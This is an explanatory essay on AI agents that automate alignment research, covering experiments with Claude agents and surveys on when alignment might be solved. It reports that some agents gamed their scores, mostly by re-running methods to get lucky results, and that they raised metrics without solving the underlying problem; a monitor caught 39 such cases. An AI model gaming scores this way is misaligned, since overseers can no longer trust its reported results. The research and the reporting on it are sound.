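*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a broader experiment on ten kinds of failure, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and obeying disguised harmful requests. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, applied it to a small model for about 30 minutes, and received a score. The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect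 result the method closed across three to five benchmarks. An automatic check rejected methods that clearly made the model less capable.

The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures, and the best methods also worked on benchmarks the agents had never seen. In a summary of the results, Anthropic reports that the methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap, so some failures remained common.

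For comparison, 28 people with experience in AI safety research had up to eight hours each to devise methods, and produced 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic does not treat this as a direct comparison, because the people could not test and revise their ideas. Luck will also have raised the scores of the agents' winning methods, because each was the best of roughly 150. On deception, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap, while ideas from six people closed an average of 20 percent. But the agents' best method was only 20 percent better than the best human one.

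In another test, closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours looking for training data to align an early version of Opus 4.8, a somewhat more capable model. The resulting model closed 65 percent of the gap on an automated audit of behaviour, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Sonnet 5 was optimising for this audit, so the comparison probably overstates how well it did.

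These results suggest that AI can greatly shorten work on failures that people already know how to measure, which could bring forward the date at which present systems behave acceptably. But the speed depends on quick feedback. If five agents share 150 trials, each runs 30, which takes 15 hours at half an hour of training per trial. If each trial took a week, because the failure appeared only after a system had worked alone for days, the same search would take about seven months. Chen and colleagues warn that, for this reason, alignment may improve more slowly than capability.

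Some failures have no benchmark, and agents can raise a score without solving the underlying problem. The monitoring system caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by agents that re-ran the same method hoping for a better result by chance. In three case studies of similar automated research, Arcadia Impact found that the metrics often failed to capture the aim of the alignment task, and that researchers who read the agents' logs often formed wrong impressions. People would therefore still have to decide what to measure and check what the agents had done.

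Wen and colleagues write that a shortage of human researchers limits alignment progress today. If so, agents that cost about $4 an hour could greatly shorten the time to a solution. They would help much less if the main obstacle is that nobody knows how to test whether a system smarter than people is deceiving them. The experiments can't show which obstacle is the main one, because the team chose problems they could already score.

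### Asking alignment researchers for a date

No large survey appears to have asked alignment researchers when they expect a solution. The closest equivalent is an informal exercise at a 2022 AI safety meeting in London. All fourteen people present had given dates for AGI, but very few had ever estimated when alignment would be solved. The few who gave a date ended up at 2037, then fifteen years away, with no explanation for their judgements.

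The organisers then drew a bell curve centred on 2037, with a standard deviation of ten years, and compared it with public forecasts for AGI. They calculated a 59 percent chance that alignment would be solved before AGI arrived. They meant the curve only as an illustration, and it shouldn't carry much weight, since it also implies a 7 percent chance that somebody had solved alignment before the meeting.

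Forecasters on Metaculus were far less hopeful that year. Metaculus' *AI safety and timelines* reports that in April 2022 they gave a 10 percent chance that people would consider the control problem solved before the first AGI. The control problem includes alignment and other ways of controlling AI, such as restricting what it can do. Their median date for AGI was 2037, but this doesn't give a date for solving alignment, since someone who agreed with both figures could expect a solution in 2040, in 2140 or never.

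*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers on how far they agreed with various statements. Most did not think current research was on track to solve alignment before AGI, and most did not expect AGI within five years. So they generally thought that solving alignment would take more than five years at the current rate, but the survey didn't ask how much more. They were also less enthusiastic about getting AI to solve the problem, as OpenAI had planned, than about testing models and studying how they work inside. The survey came out before the recent experiments with automated researchers, so that preference may have changed.

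In 2026, the research group CaML ran a poll on how likely various claims are to hold over roughly the next two years, which a panel of 15 alignment researchers also took. One reader replied that his answers could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on how the organisers defined the terms. A poll on when alignment will be solved would have the same problem unless it defined "solved". Even with a clear definition, respondents would have no earlier solutions to learn from, and experts tend to judge badly without feedback.

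A reader of the London exercise proposed a better starting point: finding research programmes with a similar mix of theory and experiment and recording how long they took. The reader thought past research grants would be comparable to single questions within alignment, not to the whole field. Such records could therefore help estimate how long it takes to develop one method of supervising AI, but a forecaster would still have to guess how many methods a full solution needs.
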